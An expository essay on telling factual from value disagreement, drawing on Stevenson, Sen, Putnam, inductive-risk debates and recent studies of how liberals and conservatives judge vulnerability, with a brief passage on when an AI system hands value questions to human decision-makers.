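# Separating factual disagreement from value disagreement in contested questions

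## What makes a disagreement one of fact, of value, or of both?

People who disagree about what to do may disagree about the facts, about what matters, or about both. Philosophers have studied this distinction mainly to understand the nature of morality, and economists have studied it to learn how neutral their advice can be. It also matters to anyone who has to settle a dispute, because evidence can change what people believe without changing what they care about.

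Suppose a town council must decide whether to put speed cameras on its main roads. Supporters think that cameras save many lives and that a record of who drove where does little harm. Opponents think that cameras save few lives, and they object strongly to the record. The question of how many lives the cameras save has a correct answer, whether or not anyone in the town knows it, so the two camps have a *factual disagreement*, which is a difference over how the world was, is or will be, or over what causes what. They also have a *value disagreement*, which is a difference over what is good, right or important, or over how much weight each good should get. Here the value disagreement is only about weight. Nobody wants deaths on the road and hardly anybody thinks privacy is worthless, but supporters would give up more privacy to save a life than opponents would.

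Suppose a study convinces everyone of the same figure for lives saved, and they come to share their other factual beliefs too. Some opponents may then change sides, and others may not. The *value remainder* is the disagreement that would be left if both sides held the same factual beliefs. It can be all of a dispute, part of it or none of it. There can be no remainder even among people whose values differ. For example, if cameras turned out to save a great many lives, a resident who prizes privacy and one who hardly thinks about it might both vote for them.

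### Belief and attitude

The best-known version of the distinction is the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson's, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. He drew it in an essay dating from 1941, included in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963), and used "attitude" to mean any disposition to be for or against something. Two doctors who differ over the cause of an illness disagree in belief, because their beliefs cannot both be true. Two friends who want to dine together disagree in attitude if one dislikes the other's favorite restaurant, because no restaurant will satisfy both.

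Disputes about people's attitudes are disputes of fact, though they are easy to mistake for disputes of value. What people value is a fact about them, and one can be wrong about it. If one councillor expects most residents to support the cameras and another expects most to oppose them, the two disagree in belief, even if both favor the cameras, and a good poll would show who is right.

People can disagree about the facts while sharing the relevant values, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers. If both want to cure a disease but only one expects a proposed treatment to work, they disagree only about the facts. If they agree that each of two treatments would cure its own disease, but there is money for only one, they may still disagree about which disease to cure. Stevenson gave the everyday example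 of a boy who accepts everything his mother tells him about the dangers of football and still wants to play.

Most moral arguments involve disagreement about both facts and values. Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute in which the union holds that the workers ought to get more and the company holds that they ought not. They may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that the clash of attitudes nonetheless determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. Once the company comes to favor higher pay, the union has no reason to keep arguing about living costs, even if the two still disagree about them. But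 agreeing on every figure does not end the argument if the company still opposes the raise.

Attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child, for example, stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. When a disagreement in attitude rests on a disagreement in belief, settling the belief settles the dispute, but otherwise the dispute continues. Stevenson thought two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, overlook no evidence, and still disagree because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say how often that happens. He considered the assumption that shared beliefs will always bring shared attitudes a useful working rule, because it keeps people looking for the beliefs on which they differ, but he thought no evidence supported it.

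Stevenson's definition is too strict in one respect, because it counts people as disagreeing only when they are not content to leave each other's beliefs or attitudes alone. A newer version of the same article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an objection by the philosopher Michael Ridge, that two people can surely disagree without knowing that the other exists. The article's answer is that Stevenson meant the activity of having a disagreement, not the state of being in one. Anyone who infers disagreement from the survey answers of people who never meet is referring to the state.

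The feeling of disagreement also depends on more than the distance between two people's beliefs. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 adults in the United States to rate how true they thought three statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then saw the ratings of twelve invented characters and marked how much they disagreed with each. Their answers depended on the gap between the ratings, but also on other things, such as how extreme the participant's own belief was. People in a heated argument over cameras may therefore differ less in their beliefs than they feel they do.

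### Five kinds of premise

A *premise* is a claim that a conclusion rests on. The conclusion "The council should install cameras" rests on several premises, which can't all be investigated in the same way.

| Kind of premise | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Most drivers on the ring road break the speed limit. | Measurement, or reliable records |
| Forecast | Traffic on the ring road will double within ten years. | Time; until then, models and past trends can only shift the odds |
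| Causal claim | Cameras prevent fatal crashes. | A comparison with what would have happened without cameras, ideally from a trial at randomly chosen sites |
| Definition | A camera that reads license plates is a form of surveillance. | A common decision on how to use the word |
| Evaluation | A driver's privacy matters more than a small gain in safety. | No observation by itself; people can argue, and failing that they can bargain or vote |

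Disagreements over current facts, forecasts and causal claims are all factual, but they can be hard to settle, particularly when they concern causes. Councils tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. A bad year is partly bad luck, so crashes at those places would often have fallen the next year without a camera, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the camera's effect. Two residents can accept the same crash records and disagree about what the cameras did. Forecasts are even harder to settle, because the council has to act before anyone can check them.

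Definitions are neither facts nor values, but differing definitions can make people appear to disagree when they don't. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, define value disagreement as a conflict of evaluative convictions, and they ask what distinguishes a genuine conflict from people talking past each other. In one of their examples, one speaker calls a chair by the designer Gerrit Rietveld bad, meaning bad as a chair, and another calls it good, meaning good as a work of art. Both could be right. A practical test is to remove the disputed word. The two camps were arguing only over the word "surveillance" if they can describe what the camera records, who sees it and for how long without using that word, and then find nothing left to argue about.

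Often, though, something is left. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, imagines two economists at odds over who is poor. One holds that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care do not live in poverty. The other holds that they do, if they can afford nothing beyond those needs. This looks like a disagreement about a definition, or about a fact that a household survey could establish. Mongin traces it to a different source: the first economist thinks the bare necessities a fairly tolerable condition and the second thinks them a bad one, and they will get nowhere until they discuss that. (Claims such as "these people are poor" describe and evaluate at once, and some philosophers doubt that such mixed claims can ever come apart cleanly.)

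People often leave evaluations unstated. "Cameras prevent deaths, so we should have them" is incomplete without the premise that fewer deaths would be a good thing. Pattanaik (2019) makes the same point about welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by how well off they leave people. We can't conclude that one society is better than another, even in some respects, just because its people are healthier, better educated and freer. We must also assume that health, education and freedom are good. This assumption may seem too obvious to state, but it is still a value judgment. Every argument for doing something therefore contains an evaluation, whether stated or not. But not every dispute about what to do is a value disagreement, because when both sides share the evaluation, their difference must lie in one of the other premises.

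### Basic and derived values

Many of the values people state are conclusions drawn from other beliefs. For example, "cameras are good" may follow from "saving lives is good" and the causal claim that cameras save lives. Someone who holds it for that reason will give it up if they learn that cameras don't save lives, though they will still value saving lives.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished basic from non-basic value judgments in a 1967 essay, which Putnam (2004) quotes at length in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. A value judgment is basic for a person if no conceivable change in that person's factual assumptions would lead them to revise it. Otherwise it is non-basic, or *derived*. Sen's example is the judgment that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output. Someone who holds it probably believes that faster growth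 of money causes inflation. If that theory is disputed, the person may fall back on a deeper judgment, that governments should do nothing that leads to inflation. That judgment may in turn depend on beliefs about what inflation does to people, and the same test can be applied to whatever judgment lies beneath it. Sen remarked that a person with only basic values could answer every moral question within reach without knowing any facts, and such people seem to be rare.

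Sen was arguing partly against another economist, Lionel Robbins. Robbins held that analysis can help people who disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine". His example of a disagreement about ends was the morality of charging interest. Sen asked how anyone could know that this disagreement was about ends. A critic may object to interest only because they believe it ruins poor borrowers, and that belief can be tested against evidence.

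The test can prove that a judgment is derived, since a single imagined change of circumstances that flips someone's verdict is enough, but it cannot prove that a judgment is basic. As Sen pointed out, nobody has considered every possible set of facts, so people's own word that a judgment is basic is not conclusive, and a long run of hypothetical questions shows only that the judgment has held so far. The same limit applies to any value remainder, because what looks like a clash of ultimate values may depend on a factual belief that nobody thought to question.

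The distinction between facts and values doesn't match the distinction between means and ends. In the speed camera dispute, both camps want safe roads and private journeys. Mongin observes that reasoning about means takes one end as fixed and ranks the ways of reaching it. Such reasoning can't settle the town's argument, which is about whether to reach one end with a certain sacrifice or a different end with a different sacrifice. Choosing what looks like a technical means, such as the rule on money growth in Sen's example, can also involve values. Mongin uses a similar rule, the monetarprists' proposal that central banks keep money growing at a constant rate. Milton Friedman argued for it by weighing the lasting damage of inflation against temporary gains in employment, and another economist could accept all his predictions but weigh them differently.

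### Whether moral claims can be true

Stevenson believed that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes for or against something, so moral disagreement is fundamentally a clash of attitudes. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. To a realist, "privacy matters more than a small gain in safety" is a belief like any other, and if two people disagree about it, one of them is wrong. That might seem to make every value disagreement a factual one.

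Moral realism makes value disagreements factual only if "factual" covers moral facts as well. A realist can still ask whether a dispute would survive agreement on the non-moral facts. Realists do ask this when they answer critics who cite the amount of moral disagreement as evidence that there are no moral truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), a common reply is that many moral disputes grow out of non-moral ones, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Such disputes are not evidence against realism. Realists and their critics can therefore agree on how to tell whether any value disagreement remains once the non-moral facts are settled, although a realist will call it a disagreement about moral truth and Stevenson would have called it a disagreement in attitude. Mongin similarly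 holds that one can work out what role value judgments play in economics without first deciding whether they are true or false.

The same article calls moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. This standard is stricter than the one for the value remainder, because people who share all their factual beliefs may still reason badly, lack imagination or favor themselves. Suppose two neighbors agree on all the facts about the cameras, but one opposes them because that neighbor likes to drive fast. Their dispute belongs to the value remainder, but it might end if the neighbor who likes to drive fast were a little more impartial.

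The theories do differ on what to do next. A realist has reason to keep looking for the right answer. Stevenson thought that every kind of reasoning might fail to settle a dispute, and that the two sides would then have to try to move each other with oratory, or submit the case to an arbitrator because both preferred a decision to a deadlock.

### Escalation

Suppose that the council hands the whole question to an AI system. The system can look up where the crashes happened and weigh the studies of what cameras do, and people can check its answers against the evidence. They have no comparable way to check its answer to how much privacy a saved life is worth, and if it gives one anyway, it replaces the residents' weighting with its own or its developer's. It could instead *escalate* that part, which means passing the decision to a human reviewer or to a collective procedure, such as a vote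 or a citizens' panel. If the system escalates everything, residents have to vote on whether cameras prevent crashes, which they could have learned from the studies, and if it escalates nothing, it makes a choice about privacy that they did not ask it to make. Escalating only the value remainder would avoid both faults, but the system would first have to work out what the residents would still disagree about if they held the same factual beliefs. By Sen's argument, it could never be certain that the remaining disagreement did not depend on some further factual belief.

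## Can facts and values be separated at all?

Finding the value remainder in a dispute requires separating its factual claims from its evaluations. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can do this cleanly in the disputes people care about most, though they seldom deny that facts and values differ. Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, rejects the ideal of a science free of social and ethical values, but also holds that neither descriptive nor normative claims can, on their own, justify claims of the other kind. These critics worry that evaluations get into factual claims through the words people use, the amount of evidence they demand, the questions they study and the sources they trust.

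### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate *thick*, a term that Alexandrova credits to Bernard Williams in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. *Thin* concepts, such as "good" and "right", evaluate without describing much. The usual example of a thick concept is "cruel". Parents who hear that their child's teacher is very cruel learn something about how the teacher behaves, and they also hear a criticism. Putnam points out that a speaker who called someone both very cruel and a good man would have to explain the remark. Yet a historian can use the same word simply to report why a people rebelled against its king.

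Williams still kept a version of the distinction between fact and value. According to Putnam, Williams thought that a finished physics could describe the world as it is apart from any observer, and that this description would not include the word "cruel". But it would not include "speed camera" or "crash" either, so this version of the distinction is of little use to a town council debating speed cameras.

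A more useful defense is to split the word into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and an attitude against whatever fits the description. The British philosopher R. M. Hare seems to have favored this approach for "cruel". Putnam answers that nobody can supply the description. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person so that the gift comes to nothing may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam argues that to apply the word well to new cases, people must be able to at least imagine seeing things from the evaluative standpoint of those who use it.

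Hare also argued that people can use such words without evaluating anything. He cited a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face and afterwards admitted, with a grin, that "it was rude". Putnam thinks the boy could have been evaluating, because he may have meant that rudeness is a fault but that the other boy deserved it this time.

Even if Putnam is right that no neutral phrase matches "cruel" in every case, people in a dispute can leave the word out, just as the two camps in the speed camera dispute could do without "surveillance". Two parents who disagree about the teacher may agree that he read a failing pupil's essay aloud and went on after the class began to laugh, and then argue about whether a teacher may do that. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction on other grounds but doubts that thick concepts refute it. He thinks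 the argument is too good to be true because it draws a large philosophical conclusion from the undisputed fact that people use such concepts.

Leaving the word out also leaves out something people want to know, though. In *Fact and Value*, Dupré considers the sentence "The United States is a violent country". A sociologist could replace it with the number of murders per person and of reported cases of domestic violence. Dupré replies that people want to know whether the resulting number is high or low, or good or bad, because they want to know what to do about it. Calling the country violent gives a politician a reason to act and a traveler a reason to stay away, while an index gives neither until somebody interprets it. He grants that "electrons have negative charge" is free of values (other than the value of knowing things), but only because so little that people care about depends on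 it. Dupré is right about all this, but separating facts from values only requires that the evaluation be made as a separate step, where people can see it and object.

### Mixed claims about well-being

Scientists can't always leave the loaded word out, because sometimes it names the thing they study. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it concerns a cause or a statistical relation and if the definition of at least one of its variables depends on a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is one of her examples. Some psychologists take well-being to be a favorable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions. Others take it to be satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or a kind of flourishing that includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. To choose among these is to take a position on what is good for people. (Claims that a group is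 vulnerable are mixed in the same way.)

The choice of measure can decide the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later researchers have questioned the finding about emotional well-being. But whenever two measures diverge, economists can disagree about whether growth makes people better off, just as Mongin's two economists disagreed about who is poor.

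The standard solution, which goes back to the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to put the definition into an if-clause: "If well-being is satisfaction with life, then a higher income raises it." People can accept that sentence whatever they think well-being is. Alexandrova objects that somebody must still choose which definitions go into the if-clause. The public disagrees about them, and scientists can't test every candidate, since in some traditions well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. She also doesn't think scientists should just measure and leave the values to philosophers or voters. Choices about value recur throughout the research, for example when a psychologist has to say what counts as healthy parental involvement. Scientists also learn about values from the facts they study. Developmental psychologists count attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because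 they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers these objections. Scientists could adopt the definition most people hold, or report how many people hold each. They could also pick a definition merely because nobody has tested it yet. And if scientists know something about values, the philosophers or voters who choose the definition ought to listen to them, so the division of labor doesn't waste their knowledge. The if-clause also guards against two dangers that worry Alexandrova, that scientists will overlook a value judgment they have made and that they will impose it on people with good reason to reject it.

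Peters has the stronger argument for the purpose of separating a dispute into its parts. A science of well-being may face an endless list of definitions, but the parties to a dispute usually hold two or three, so one conditional for each is enough. The conditionals don't determine which definition to use, but Alexandrova's own rules help with that. She asks researchers to state the value judgments in their measures and then check whether the result holds on every definition in contention. If it does, nobody needs to settle the definition. If it doesn't, she would have the people affected make the choice along with the scientists. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete. The final measure included both reported happiness and objective items such as life expectancy.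 Mixed claims therefore limit how far facts and values can be separated, because some questions that look factual have no single answer until someone has made a value judgment.

### How much evidence is enough

Even a descriptive claim can hide a value judgment, because people have to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. Suppose Ruth and Omar sit on a board that must approve or ban a new solvent. They have read the same studies, and both put the chance that it is toxic at 5 percent. Ruth thinks approving a toxic solvent would be fifty times as bad as banning a harmless one, and Omar thinks it would be five times as bad.

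If a needless ban does one unit of harm, then for Ruth the expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units from approval and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units from a ban, so she votes for the ban. For Omar, the expected harm from approval is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 units, and the figure for a ban is the same as Ruth's, so he votes to approve. A person who thinks a wrong approval is *k* times as bad as a wrong ban should approve only if the chance of toxicity is below 1/(1 + *k*), which is about 2 percent for Ruth and about 17 percent for Omar. If Omar announces "It is safe" and Ruth answers "We can't say that", a listener will think they disagree about toxicology, although both put the chance of toxicity at 5 percent.

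Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk requires scientists to make value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner found the same choice in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level will raise a false alarm about one time in twenty when there is nothing to find, and that level is used only by convention. He also remarked that it would be interesting to know how sure the Manhattan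 Project scientists had to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that scientists must make value judgments if they accept hypotheses, and concluded that they shouldn't accept them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a veterinarian to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is clean might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a laboratory that just declares the batch clean can't serve both. The laboratory should instead report the probability and let each of them decide.

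This works for Ruth and Omar. Once they both say "5 percent" instead of "safe", they have no factual disagreement, and their value disagreement consists of two numbers, fifty and five. The example shows that "safe" contained a hidden value judgment, not that facts and values can't be separated.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that scientists who report a probability of 5 percent accept the hypothesis that it is 5 percent, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability attached. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas renews Rudner's objection. She argues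 that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong and someone must judge whether it is good enough, so reporting a probability only moves the value judgment to the assessment of the estimate, where it is harder to see.

The regress matters less in a single decision than it seems to. If Ruth can't tell whether the chance of toxicity is 3 percent or 7 percent, and thinks the two equally likely, then her overall chance is still 5 percent and her vote is the same. This assumes that she can put a probability on her own doubts. Jeffrey acknowledged that the leading statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody could justify such a probability.

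Douglas's practical objection is harder to answer, because it concerns choices that scientists make long before they have a probability to report. In a dioxin study completed in 1978, which regulators used to set policy, researchers dosed rats for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts read the same slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Counting the doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out makes it look less dangerous and may lead to rules that are too weak. One industry-sponsored re-reading helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Any probability that a scientist reported to a regulator would already depend on these judgments, and the scientist couldn't always say how much difference they made. For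 example, researchers who take causes of death from death certificates know that the certificates are unreliable for some rare cancers but don't know how unreliable.

The remedy for mixed claims also suits the slides. Analysts can count the doubtful cases as tumors, then count them as harmless, and see whether the difference in estimated risk would change anyone's vote. They can do this for a few large judgments but not for the hundreds of small ones in any study. Someone must also put the result into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate results. An adviser who must call a risk "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide where to draw the lines, as Omar did when he said "safe".

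Inductive risk thus limits how far facts and values can be separated, but it doesn't make separating them impossible, and Douglas doesn't claim that it does. She insists that values may help determine how much evidence a claim needs but may never replace evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She also expects that scientists who state their value judgments openly will more easily see where they disagree and why, which is a reason to separate facts and values as far as possible.

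### Which facts get studied

People decide which research questions to fund based on what they think is important. Rudner thought this argument was much too weak to show that science involves value judgments, because his opponents could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science begins. The reply is correct if the issue is whether the findings are true, since caring about road deaths doesn't bias a count of them.

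A set of findings can be accurate and still favor one side. A council debating road cameras might have ten years of crash records but no record of how often officials looked up a driver's movements. Supporters and opponents could agree on everything in the crash records, and the opponents would still lack the facts they need. Alexandrova takes a similar case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Researchers who think of divorce only as a loss will measure shock and loneliness soon afterwards. Those who think of it as a transformation have reason to follow the same people for years to see how they cope. Both may report accurately, but a reader who saw only one set of results would get a distorted picture of divorce.

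Dupré finds the same kind of selection in economics, where a distribution of goods is called Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If one person owned everything and enjoyed owning all of it, that distribution would be Pareto optimal, because giving a crust of bread to a starving child would make the owner slightly less happy. Economists who report only whether a distribution is Pareto optimal say nothing false, but they leave out whether it is just.

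The remedy is to study more facts. Before the research begins, each side can name the findings that would affect its verdict, and the inquiry can cover both lists. This takes time and money, and the decision may be due long before the neglected studies are finished. Until then, people tend to treat the lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm. Selection therefore limits what separating facts from values can achieve by a given date, but the two remain distinct.

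### Whom to believe

All these repairs assume that both sides will believe the right study once it exists. In *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe conflicts where this assumption fails. They call a moral disagreement *radical* when it shows most of a list of features such as intense emotion, polarization, persistence even under good conditions for resolving it, and dispute over what counts as evidence and who counts as a reliable source. They still recommend picking out the factual claims, because more research may settle some of them, but they warn that claims about the distant past or the future may be practically impossible to settle. Agreement is even harder to reach when one side distrusts a whole type of evidence. One group may regard a person's unusual mental state as a chemical imbalance, another as a normal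 variation, and a third as a blessing or a curse. Another study of brain chemistry will do little to persuade people who think chemistry is the wrong place to look.

Putnam's work suggests why such disputes can be so stubborn. Scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and successful at prediction, and he counts these preferences as values too. People who believe such theories come closer to the truth than the teachings of a religious authority or a political party do so because they have judged the record by those same standards. Putnam considers this circular justification enough for most of us, but it gives someone who starts from a different authority no reason to switch.

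Most distrust is shallower than that. Residents who dismiss each other's experts on speed cameras will usually still believe the coroner about who died. Distrust of an agency often rests on beliefs about its past errors or who funds it, which people can check. Two sides can also agree on a study's design before either knows the result, which makes the result more awkward to reject.

Separation fails as a method, though, when the two sides trust none of the same sources. They still disagree about facts, and each can still say what it would want if the other side were right. But nobody can establish the facts to the satisfaction of both, so nobody can observe what disagreement would remain once the facts were settled. An arbiter who declares one side's sources reliable has taken that side. This is the only objection in the debate that defeats separation outright, and it does so only in disputes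 where the sides have no trusted source in common.

### How much separation is enough

The sociologist Allan Mazur thought that philosophers had set the standard too high. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, written with Marino and Becker, he argued that factual claims need to be free only of blatant evaluations, not of all values. They can still contain values that all the contending groups share, or values too subtle to affect a practical decision. For his purposes, "How many cancers a year will this nuclear plant cause?" is a factual question, while "How many cancers a year should we accept in exchange for its electricity?" is not. The word "cancer" isn't neutral, but it favors neither side because everyone wants to avoid the disease.

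The same reasoning considerably weakens the argument about thick concepts. If two parents agree that a teacher should not be cruel and agree on which acts are cruel, they can treat "Is he cruel?" as a question about what he did. The word is a problem only when they disagree about which acts count as cruel or how much cruelty matters.

Mazur saw a greater obstacle in the way adversaries phrase their factual claims. Someone who says that radiation "probably" increases all cancers has given no test for "probably". An opponent of supersonic airliners hypothesized that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by a global average of "up to 20 percent", which any reduction would confirm. It is also nearly impossible to prove that something does no harm. If a critic alleged that apple juice is dangerous, its defenders could report only that they had found no effect on the illnesses they had examined,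 and the public might start to worry. None of these difficulties involves values. A neutral referee can ask for a version of the claim that evidence could refute, as Mazur did with some success in a dispute over power lines.

The weak point in his standard is the phrase "all the contending groups". The groups consulted may share a value that other people reject, and then none of them will notice it. Alexandrova reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" A panel of such economists would find no value judgment in a report that measured every benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, though people who think well-being, or justice, consists of something else would find one at once. Whether a factual claim is neutral enough therefore depends on who gets to read it before the decision.

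## How much moral and political disagreement rests on different beliefs about the world?

Researchers have tried to measure this by asking the same people what they believe, what they value and what they think should be done, then checking whether beliefs or values better predict people's verdicts. They usually report the share of the variation in verdicts that a measure "explains", which here means only that it predicts. The share is 0 percent if knowing someone's beliefs doesn't help in guessing their verdict, and 100 percent if it allows a perfect guess. Psychologists using this method have recently argued that American liberals and conservatives differ mainly in their beliefs, while economists using it have found that values matter more. Much of the difference between these conclusions comes from what each group of researchers counted as a belief.

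### Who can be a victim?

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that moral disagreement across politics comes from different beliefs about who is vulnerable. They conclude from twelve studies that people across the political spectrum judge right and wrong in the same way, by whether somebody vulnerable gets hurt. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* (Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues), describes how they measure these beliefs. Participants rate from 1 to 5 how far they think someone or something is "especially vulnerable" to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimization, and the researchers average the three ratings. The averages were stable over a week, correlating at 0.83 or more on every theme among the 758 people who answered twice.

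In one survey, 932 Americans rated the vulnerability of twelve targets, grouped into four clusters. The average ratings were 4.1 for the environment (such as coral reefs), 3.9 for marginalized groups (such as undocumented immigrants), 2.5 for powerful people (such as state troopers), and 1.8 for the divine (including God and the Bible). More conservative participants rated the environment (a correlation of –0.36) and marginalized groups (–0.47) as less vulnerable, and the powerful (0.29) and the divine (0.26) as more vulnerable. The pattern was the same, though mostly weaker, among 1,832 religious Americans. Even strong conservatives thought immigrants more vulnerable than police officers, so the two sides agreed on which group was more vulnerable but not on how much more.

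Another 400 people judged three acts that liberals tend to condemn, such as detaining immigrants at the border for long periods, and three that conservatives tend to condemn, such as burning the American flag. People's conservatism explained 31 percent of the variation in judgments of the first three acts and 21 percent for the others. Adding the vulnerability ratings raised those figures by 11 and 10 percentage points. It also shrank the coefficient for ideology by a little over a third for the first three acts and by a third for the others. If different beliefs about vulnerability fully explained why liberals and conservatives judge these acts differently, and the ratings captured those beliefs well, the coefficient should have fallen close to zero.

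Womick and colleagues also tried to change people's views of who is vulnerable in an experiment with 506 people. Participants read about the head of an investment bank who hurries past a homeless man when he asks her for money. Before judging her, one group wrote a few sentences about how she might be vulnerable, another wrote about how he might be, and the rest wrote nothing. People who had written about the banker rated the wrongness of her conduct at 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.34 among those who had written nothing. Writing about the homeless man made almost no difference (4.38), probably because people already thought him very vulnerable.

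Thinking about how someone might get hurt can soften people's judgment of that person. The experiment doesn't show that a new factual belief caused this, because nobody learned anything new about either person. A few minutes spent imagining a stranger's troubles may make people kinder to her whatever they believe.

### Different moral weights

Womick and colleagues are arguing against *moral foundations theory*, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop. The theory holds that moral judgment draws on several separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It also holds that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five. According to *Spanning our differences*, an article on disagreement in medicine, Haidt thinks moral disagreement is often about how much weight to give each concern.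 Haidt and Graham go further in a passage quoted in *Cognition from life*, writing that conservatives have "many moral concerns that liberals simply do not recognize as moral concerns". If they are right, a conservative and a liberal can agree that burning a flag hurts nobody and still disagree about whether it is wrong, because only one of them cares much about loyalty to the nation. That would be a value disagreement, which studying the effects of flag burning would not resolve.

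Womick and colleagues object that the theory is circular. Its questionnaire asks for moral judgments about matters such as sex and religion, and researchers then use the answers to explain those same kinds of judgments. They also object that its questions favor conservative examples. The questions about authority bring to mind preachers and police officers, but liberals are more willing to defer to authorities such as environmentalists.

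*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports two studies that tested the second objection by changing whom the questions were about. When the questions were about political moderates, conservatives still endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals did, which suggests a real difference in values. But when questions about care were about conservatives, conservative participants cared more than liberal ones. The objection is therefore partly right, and the usual questionnaire probably measures both what people value and whose side they are on.

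Studies of moral dilemmas have also found a difference in values. Participants judge, for example, whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports three such studies, two with Americans and one with Britons, in which liberals responded more than conservatives to how good or bad the consequences would be. The two sides gave about equal weight to moral rules. They therefore differed in the weight they gave to consequences, though this isn't quite the difference Haidt and Graham would lead one to expect.

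Womick and colleagues compared the two accounts directly by asking 484 people about eight issues, including transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance (Dolan, 2026, *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*). The vulnerability ratings predicted people's positions beyond what the moral foundations could, and they predicted positions much better on issues to do with the environment and marginalized groups. But the comparison favored the vulnerability ratings, because a question about how vulnerable immigrants are is much closer to a question about immigration policy than a question about the importance of loyalty is. Specific questions tend to predict specific opinions better than general ones do, even when the general principle produced both the specific answer and the opinion.

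### Is "vulnerable" a factual judgment?

Womick and colleagues treat judgments of vulnerability as "informational assumptions", the psychologist Elliot Turiel's term for beliefs about the world that shape moral judgments without being moral themselves. They point out that the fact that children are easily hurt is neither good nor evil. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the team, concluded in the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people who want to reduce political conflict should address perceptions of vulnerability, because the two sides' underlying values "aren't that different to begin with".

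That conclusion depends on "vulnerable" being a factual word, but in this questionnaire it is only partly factual. "Vulnerable to being harmed" is close to factual, since researchers can count assaults on immigrants or measure the loss of coral. But judging how "vulnerable to mistreatment" people are requires a view of how they ought to be treated. Two people may agree on how many state troopers get hit, sworn at or fired each year, but if only one of them thinks swearing at a trooper is mistreatment, that person will rate troopers as more vulnerable. Womick and colleagues themselves describe harm, mistreatment and victimization as words people use when someone "suffers from being treated unjustly". A rating that includes a judgment of injustice will naturally predict judgments of wrongness, so their charge of circularity partly applies to their own measure.

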